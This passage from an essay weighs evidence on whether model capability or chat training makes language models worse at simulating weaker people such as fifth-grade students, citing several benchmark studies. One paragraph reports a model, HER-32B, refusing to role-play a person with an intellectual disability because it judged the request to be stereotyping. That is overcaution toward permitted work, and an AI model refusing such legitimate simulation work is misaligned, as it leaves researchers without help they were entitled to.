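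*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models tend to simulate people better. It had 45 models predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets. The best model scored only 40.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than giving every option equal probability and 100 is a perfect prediction. Scores rose with model size and had a correlation of 0.939 with performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge-intensive reasoning.

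Chat training improved predictions where most people agreed and worsened them where people were divided. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to better instruction-following, and the decline to the training concentrating models' predictions on too few answers. The decline therefore comes from chat training rather than from general capability.

These results, however, concern predicting mistakes rather than making them. Hu and colleagues asked the chat models to write a percentage for each option, so the models never had to answer wrongly themselves. In Jiang and colleagues' work, the model did much better when it predicted a student's answers than when it played the student. Capability may well improve a model's knowledge of how weaker people answer without making it more willing or able to answer that way.

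Safety policies occasionally prevent a model from simulating incompetence. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model called HER-32B that sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, because it treated the request as conflicting with rules against stereotyping vulnerable groups. Such refusals don't show what the model could do, and they probably explain few of the missed targets in tests where models play ordinary fifth-graders.

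Wording has a larger effect. Balog and Bakken's request for 65–70% accuracy brought Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite about 21 points closer to the target and raised its rank correlation with the pupils' difficulties from 0.220 to 0.320. The model was the same under both prompts, so its capability cannot explain the difference. Llama-3.3-70B did not follow the same instruction, so vague wording is not the only cause of these failures either.

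The best remaining defence of the strong form is that developers usually add knowledge, reasoning and assistant training together, so people who use the newest models may see simulations get worse whatever the cause. That may be true of particular products, but anyone who argues this way has given up the claim that capability itself is to blame. The cause matters for building a better simulator, because a developer can fine-tune the most capable model available on real students' answers if the problem is assistant training, but should start with a weaker model if the problem is capability.
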